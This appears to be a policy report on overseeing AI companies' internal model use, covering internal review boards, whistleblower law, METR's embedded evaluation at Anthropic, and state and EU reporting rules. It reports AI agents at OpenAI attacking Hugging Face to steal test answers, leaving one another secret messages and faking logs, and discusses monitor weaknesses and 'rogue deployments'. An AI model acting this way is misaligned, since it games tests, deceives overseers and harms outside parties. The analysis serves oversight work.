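Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has a published right to a list of internal models. Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies that would deal with internal deployment specifically. One is a team of the company's technical and governance staff, and the other is an overseeing board, preferably of independent experts. They would work as follows:

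1. Before anyone else in the company can use a new model, the team tests it for dangerous abilities and for "scheming", the hidden pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. The team then adds the safeguards that the company has promised for a model of that kind.
2. The team reports the results to the board, along with a system card describing what the model can do.
3. The board can ask for more tests or outside advice. It then decides whether the company may use the model at all.
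4. If it approves, the board writes a policy on who may use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access, for example, and sales staff none. Only then does the team switch the model on.
5. The board shares relevant documents with the employees who use the model and with selected government agencies.
6. Afterwards, the board can review usage daily, inspect access permissions and ask about changes to the model. It looks again after any near miss.

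At OpenAI, a board like this could have treated the server crash on 4 July as a near miss and stopped the tests from restarting three days later. It might instead have made the same mistake as the staff, but people outside the project would at least have considered the question.

The plan's main weakness is that the board depends on a team whose members work for the chief executive. If the chief executive never gives the team a model to test, the board won't receive a report on it. Stix and colleagues also want the board to have system logs and dashboards showing how people use the models. These offer better protection if they cover all the company's chips, since a large secret project would have to run on some of them. But someone would have to study this data every day, and part-time directors would need staff to do that.

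The board also needs protection from being disbanded or overruled. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an outside board may fail without it, and give OpenAI's 2023 board as an example.

### How compartments weaken the check from employees

Employees can notice a project that managers hide from the board, and a report is more likely when more of them understand the project. Suppose each person who understands a dangerous project has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If ten people understand it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 82% (0.98^10). If 200 people do, that chance is below 2%. Real colleagues influence one another and may all own shares in the company, so 200 employees are a weaker check than in this example, but they are still much harder to keep quiet than ten.

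Compartmentalising a project reduces the number of people who understand it, but can also leave many people with fragments of information that mean little on their own. One OpenAI team noticed in May that agents from different tests were communicating with each other, but didn't realise how serious it was. In a strictly compartmentalised company, such a team might not be allowed to ask its colleagues what the agents were working on.

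Forethought recommends dividing training work among separate teams, which makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. This division can also hide a plot, because an employee who sees only the training data may not recognise a secret loyalty that someone else is planting.

Companies can reduce the conflict between transparency and security by restricting methods and weights more tightly than basic facts about projects. They could show every employee a list of internal models, with each project's purpose, its share of the company's chips and who can use the model, while letting only a few people see the training code. Stix and colleagues propose giving system cards and usage policies to employees with access to a model. Sharing the basic facts with all other employees would help expose a model that only executives can use.

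More people could then leak the list. Rivals would learn something about the company's priorities from a leak, but they would not get weights or training methods. The employees who told Axios about their worries over unreleased models also revealed nothing that thieves could copy.

### What an employee may lawfully report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that also requires companies to report on internal use, protects employees of frontier AI developers who raise concerns, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a suspicious training run while doing other work may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government.

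Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". The company may not punish the employee for the report or use a contract to prevent it.

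SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. An executive's private copy of a model might fit none of these if the executive closely directs it. An employee who reported it would then have to show that the company had broken a rule, for instance by publishing a misleading statement about its risks. The definition also covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, which may exclude many of Anthropic's recent models if McCandlish's figures are right.

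SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company, give them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The quarterly reports give directors a source of information besides the chief executive, though a lot can happen in three months at the current pace of AI research.

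The evidence itself may be a trade secret. Test scores or a training log can qualify if they are valuable because competitors don't know them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from trade-secret claims in some situations:

| Where the employee takes the secret | Is there immunity? |
| --- | --- |
| a government official or a lawyer, in confidence | yes, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |
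| a court | yes, if the employee files it under seal |
| a journalist or the public | no |

This leaves a gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law, but the federal immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation. A company might therefore threaten a trade-secret claim even if it couldn't enforce its confidentiality contract, and a court would have to decide whether SB 53 barred the claim. The employee can lower the risk by describing what the model can do and who is using it, without handing over code or training methods.

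The federal immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access to files. An employee who suspects that another team is hiding a model can report the suspicion, but may face prosecution for breaking into that team's systems to prove it. Someone with access to every compartment then has to investigate the report.

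## Outside evaluators working inside the company

Employees who suspect a hidden project need an investigator who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Embedded evaluators could do that job. They are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, then report their conclusions to the public. The company can show them things it would never publish, as long as they keep the details confidential.

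In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading AI company host a team of outside evaluators, as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its models and of the training that produces them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other leading companies. His two reasons for slowing down were the growing role of AI in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

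### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has given them company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that their access to internal tools and systems is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This comparison is more informative than "employee-like", because an ordinary employee may see very little at a company that restricts information internally.

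Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that METR can publish its conclusions about safety and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove sensitive material first. The company explained that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

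In return, METR may tell readers that Anthropic removed something, and whether any finding depends significantly on it. Suppose METR discovered that a few executives were using a model nobody else could use. If Anthropic could redact silently, it could delete the paragraph, and readers would never suspect that the model existed. Pozen would call this a deep secret. Under the actual terms, METR could tell readers that a finding rested on evidence it had to leave out. The model would then be a shallow secret, and a director or legislator would know to ask about it.

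This right covers only what METR has seen. If the executives never gave the team access to their project, there would be nothing to redact or flag. Having the same access as the risk assessment team helps only if that team knows about every project. OpenAI's safety committee and the boards that Stix and colleagues propose have the same weakness.

Evaluators are also a security risk. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so its staff could learn a training trick at one company and pass it to a rival. Working on Anthropic's equipment makes it harder for them to take files, but they could still remember what they saw. Hackers have also targeted METR. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and run up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through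 an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

### How METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Nine of those eleven weeks had passed before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, most of which it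 used to analyse the data.

METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models have improved at well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal, since October 2025 with how quickly they improved from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's capability index, AECI. The speed-up is the number of points gained per year in the recent period divided by the number in the earlier one. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 would be a speed-up of 1.9.

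| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| AECI scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores when METR includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Every figure is above 1, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval covers only the statistical noise in one analysis. Estimates from different methods span a wider range, and at the low end of that range progress has barely sped up.

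METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would suggest that the main estimate overstates the change, while the second would cast less doubt on that estimate.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Because a company can also speed up by hiring researchers or buying chips, METR needed figures on staff and computing power as well as benchmark scores.

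An outsider could have done part of this work, since the public can test released models. But the interviews and the data on staff and internal AI use were available only inside the company, and METR could hardly have estimated AI's share without them.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the best evidence for them. METR included a table separating the important evidence it could discuss from the evidence it couldn't. It also said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

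Readers can therefore debate the benchmark estimate, its interval and the results of other methods, but they can't judge the evidence that persuaded METR most. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This makes the lack of access worse, because a second opinion from an outside scientist would help most with ambiguous evidence.

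Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because evidence of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic may also show a rival how to do the same. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections fail when the inspector can't check one thing without seeing another. But the reason is very broad, since almost any fact about a successful research programme could help a competitor, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic applied it narrowly.

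An outside evaluator can tell readers whether a company's redactions are justified without revealing the redacted text. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the complete original and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly.

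Some METR researchers want more than this. Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, rather than ask scientists to trust their judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so evaluators should act more like scientists producing evidence than auditors checking statements. Public evidence lets companies copy one another's safety practices, which they struggle to share privately. It brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from fast AI development. It also lets people judge the evaluators, since a friendly evaluator can hide a poor investigation behind a short verdict.

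METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this standard. It described its methods, though it withheld the prompts and code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as its writers could. Readers of the November assessment could not, because it left out most of the best evidence. Cotra had accepted that evaluators would have to work around redactions to protect intellectual property, but this went far beyond leaving out some details.

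Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Cotra mainly wants companies to learn how others align and monitor their models, while Anthropic's stated worry is about information that would help others move faster. A company could publish its alignment and monitoring methods and withhold the information that would speed others up, but anyone who asks how quickly AI research is accelerating is asking directly for what the company would withhold.

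### Two versions of the same risk report

The August 2026 risk report is an example of what readers can miss. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), the company also said it had become less confident of this because its models scored so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements.

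*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR saw the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

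METR was right about the wording. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so Anthropic couldn't tell from the evidence whether the speed-up was above or below 2. Someone who read only the public statement could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. The statement wasn't false, and Anthropic did admit to growing doubt. But it is hard to see how "roughly two" would have helped a rival more than "less than two" did.

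These figures differ from METR's own estimate of about two. Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up its research. METR's main estimate compares how fast the models improve now with how fast they improved before, whatever the cause. The two measures can differ because a research team that works twice as fast doesn't necessarily produce models that improve twice as fast.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Companies set such thresholds so that they prepare before the danger arrives. Near a threshold, a company's choice between "not yet two" and "about two" can affect whether anyone thinks it should act.

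### Monitoring looked weaker from the inside

Some of the withheld material concerned safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out a chain of claims about why the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Several claims were about the models, for example that they probably lacked strong hidden abilities. Others were about catching a model that misbehaved inside the company. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check records of what models have done, and it blocks some actions outright with measures such as sealed test environments and reviews of proposed code changes.

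In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

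They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. By publishing its verdict without the examples, METR corrected the public's impression of the monitoring without revealing how to evade it.

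If the verdict of low risk depends on the models' limited capability, it becomes less reliable with each stronger model, and Anthropic has trained several since July.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older and weaker terms than the November team. They saw the private report but had no wider access, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. The November terms let METR tell readers about redactions, and Anthropic made many, probably because a team with raw data and interviews learns many more technical secrets than reviewers who read one report. Deeper access improves an evaluator's conclusions, but the added redactions may leave readers less able to check them.

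METR has looked for the same weaknesses at other companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an assessment, led by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra earlier in 2026, of what newly trained models could get away with inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic before anyone outside knew the models existed. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", which are small operations that a model runs without permission for its own ends, such as getting more computing power.

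David Rein, a METR researcher, worked inside Anthropic as a "red-teamer", someone who attacks a system to find its faults, and found several weaknesses that models could exploit. This is apparently the exercise METR reported in March, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and again found new vulnerabilities.

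Comparing companies is useful because, if only one had let METR in, its rivals could have treated the weaknesses as that company's problem. Each time, one or two people found new faults in a few weeks, which suggests that the companies' own staff had not looked hard enough or had the same blind spots.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and can be in the building only as long as Anthropic wants it there. The article appeared in September, in response to Amodei's proposal and a month before Anthropic announced the terms.

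The first objection is based on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its funds from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but concedes that this is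 impossible to prove. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges points out are the product those companies sell.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the worry that an outside evaluator will try to please its host. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

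Still, in that review, as in October and November, METR criticised the evidence but accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may well be correct, but it means METR hasn't yet had to tell Anthropic that a valuable model is too dangerous to use. Friendship and funding would matter most if it had to. They also matter more when readers can't see the evidence, so an evaluator needs to be more independent with every redaction.

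Gyges notes that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, of whom only a fraction evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, which is less than Anthropic's staff do together in an hour. A team of METR's size can answer a well-chosen question, such as how fast capabilities are improving, but it can't watch everything a company does with its models. More money may help, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Evaluators can also use AI to read logs, though they would then have to trust a model, possibly the one they are checking.

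Evaluators need skill as well as numbers and access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Redactions make tests harder to repeat.

Besides METR, Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and said it was in early talks with more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it. Accenture is a consulting company that works for fees, so Anthropic is presumably paying it. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year and could easily survive losing one client, but the managers in charge of the contract would still want Anthropic to renew it. METR takes no fee, but it depends on the companies for access to their models, without which it could do little of its work.

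Using several evaluators with different weaknesses is sensible, provided that more than one examines the same question. If Accenture checks one set of safeguards and METR checks another, only one outside evaluator has seen each set.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, so METR's staff know the company can remove them if they cause trouble. Amodei had cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks to work alongside the employees. Gyges finds the comparison badly misleading because bank supervisors work for the government, a bank can't opt out of them, and bankers who break the law can go to prison.

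Supervisors can also order a bank to change what it does. METR can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises and publish what it finds, but it can't stop a training run or restrict who uses a model. If METR had been inside OpenAI when staff restarted their tests in July, it could have advised them to wait, but they could have ignored the advice.

The comparison also fails in a way that Gyges doesn't discuss. American bank supervisors can keep most of their findings confidential, including the overall rating they give each bank, because they have the power to act on what they know. An embedded evaluator can only inform other people, so redactions limit an evaluator much more than they would limit a supervisor.

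The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets nearly all its money from fees that those banks pay. The fees don't give any one bank much of a hold over it, because the law requires them and a bank can't refuse to pay after a critical inspection. A company gets that kind of hold over an evaluator when it can choose whether to renew the arrangement, and this applies to free access as much as to a consultant's fee.

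Regulators don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. METR's public criticism in May perhaps prompted a faster correction than some of those warnings did.

Defenders of the arrangement can also point out that Anthropic couldn't expel METR quietly. The team's presence is public, so its departure would be news, and a sudden departure after a dispute would look very bad. That gives some protection if the company cares about its reputation. It would do little to restrain executives who were close to having so much power that reputation no longer mattered, and it wouldn't help at all if they hid a project from the team.

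Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Amodei has asked governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators. This would go further if the law also specified what the evaluators may see and prevented companies from choosing or dismissing them. For now, the obligation rests mostly on promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company might satisfy it by hosting METR evaluators for a year or by paying a consultant to read one report.

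## Confidential reports to government agencies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all cover at least some internal use of AI models. Companies can't opt out of these laws, though they can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator. Most large developers follow the AI Act through a voluntary Code of Practice. Under all three laws, companies report to an agency in confidence, so officials can learn about a danger without rivals or criminals learning about it.

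### What the three regimes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using over 10^26 operations. Every three months, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, unless it tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

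The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this wording, but a company needs the regulator's agreement to change the schedule. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

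The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers internal use less directly. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report before putting a model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for a model used only inside the company is the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures rather than the model. The AI Office may therefore not get a full account of a model until months after staff start using it, if at all. Incident reporting is broader and applies throughout a model's life.

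| | California | New York | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | large frontier developers; smaller ones report incidents only | the same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | companies that have signed the Code and offer the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Report on internal use | summary of risk assessments, normally quarterly | the same | general safety framework; a Model Report only if the model goes on the market |
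| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Content of an incident report | date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether internal use was involved | the same | timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, root cause, corrective action |
| Who may read the reports | staff with a specific need to know; other officials may receive incident reports but not, apparently, summaries | authorised staff; other agencies may receive both | the AI Office, which may share information with allied governments under confidentiality agreements |
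| Public records | exempt | exempt | confidential |
| Permitted redactions | in published documents, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | the same | in the AI Office's copy, only where national security law requires them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, under the AI Act |
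| Status in December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The EU's incident reporting rules are the most demanding. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that a company must also update the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

In both states, a company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules don't mention the confidential summaries, but a company hardly needs to redact a summary because it decides what to include. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment, whereas an official reading a summary gets no such warning.

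California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe the EU $600 million. The EU can also investigate more deeply. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

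*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. So far the checking is the weaker part. Kwon and Casper found that companies in California and New York must submit summaries but not the underlying test data, and that neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. California's Office of Emergency Services may be gaining expertise, since one of the Carnegie report's writers now works there.

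The EU has more power but has only just started to use it. The European Commission says its AI Office has been receiving information from developers and holding technical talks with them since 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta hasn't signed. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show that they comply in some other way.

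### What a quarterly summary can leave out

SB 53 doesn't list what a summary must contain. The best guide is its narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which covers weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control. A company that assessed all of these risks between July and September might send an outline like the following, with invented wording:

| Part of the summary | What the company might write | What someone worried about hidden power still wouldn't know |
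| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | "We assessed the frontier models in internal use this quarter." | how many models there are, and how far ahead of the public ones |
| Weapons | "We tested whether the models give expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filters block most such requests." | who can use a copy without filters |
| Cyberattacks and crimes | "The models can attack outside systems. We run hacking tests in isolated environments." | whether anyone is directing a model to break into systems, since the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
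| Loss of control | "We found no sign that a model had evaded our control." | whose orders the models put first |
| Conclusion | "We consider the overall risk low." | which projects use the models, with how many chips, and who approved them |

Every sentence in the middle column could be true even if the company's chief executive were using a private copy of its best model to plan a takeover. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a summary can omit the private copy without misleading anyone about the risks the law defines. Those risks concern whether models might cause a disaster, while a person worried about hidden power wants to know who controls the models and what they are for.

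A company could also send less than this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess less. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of internal use, though the developer writes the framework itself.

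Some of SB 53's exclusions are a problem for anyone who fears that a government might misuse a company's AI. The law doesn't count risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It also excludes models below the 10^26 threshold, though California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change that threshold.

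New York asks slightly more about control. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and the threshold is 50% for a publicly traded company. These owners may not be the people using the company's best model. The state's power to write new rules is more promising. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office wouldn't need a new law to ask how many people can use each internal model and who is exempt from safeguards. A company might object in court that such questions go beyond the law's purpose, and the rules still wouldn't cover a model that nobody develops or runs in New York.

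Confidentiality also prevents anyone outside the Office of Emergency Services from checking a quarterly summary against other evidence, as outsiders can with public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not the allegation was right, the group could make it because the framework and the model were both public.

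### What the laws required after the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these laws. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model" and said GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI was running both models for its own tests, so this was internal deployment whether or not customers could use Sol. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. The attacking agents were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test.

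The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from two company blogs. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and that OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

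SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Most kinds involve people getting hurt or a catastrophe, neither of which happened at Hugging Face. The exception is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

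In July, Arnold and Llerena considered whether the attack met these conditions. They thought it might have happened outside such a test, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and hadn't planned for them to attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, since no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did little financial damage and was a long way from causing mass casualties.

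Evidence published since then strengthens the case for a report. Mission Local reports that in late August METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deceiving the developer. Whether the attack demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe is still debatable. An official could reasonably think it did, because hundreds of agents escaped and broke into another company, but under SB 53 the developer judges first.

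The deadlines would also have differed. If they had run from 16 July, although OpenAI may have known earlier, SB 53 would have given OpenAI until 31 July. New York's law, which uses the same definition of an incident but wasn't yet in force, would have required a report by 19 July. The EU Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have meant 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. The Code probably did cover the attack, although the Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's rules for these models until 2 August. Any report to the AI Office would have been confidential, so the public might not know whether OpenAI sent one.

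A report under SB 53 would have added little to OpenAI's blog post. Officials would have received a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified and a note that it involved internal use. They would not have learned how well OpenAI had isolated the agents, how long it took to notice the break-in or whether staff had ignored earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report surprising capabilities and failures of safety measures before anyone is harmed. They suggest a brief notice at first and a full report later, to avoid distracting staff in an emergency. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, since officials often can't know which details they need until after an incident.

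The voluntary investigation had gaps as well. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation that could cover both. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

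OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The request came late in the legislative session. In November the Carnegie report still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

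Other states have copied the weak definition. Illinois has enacted a similar law, described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Arnold and Llerena found that it defines a critical safety incident the same way California's and New York's laws do.

### Reporting on how AI builds AI

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the disclosures would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work. The proposal came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

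Asking about use has an advantage over asking about catastrophic risk, because a company that thinks its models are safe would still have to answer. If AI agents had replaced most of the people who train new models, officials could learn this before anything went wrong. In the earlier scenario of a chief executive plotting to take power, this replacement removes the human witnesses. Officials would learn more about hidden power if companies also had to name the people who instruct the agents.

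These reports would be more sensitive than today's summaries, because a full account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. An agency could ask which parts of development AI carries out, how much of the AI's work people check, and who can overrule those people, without asking for code or training recipes.

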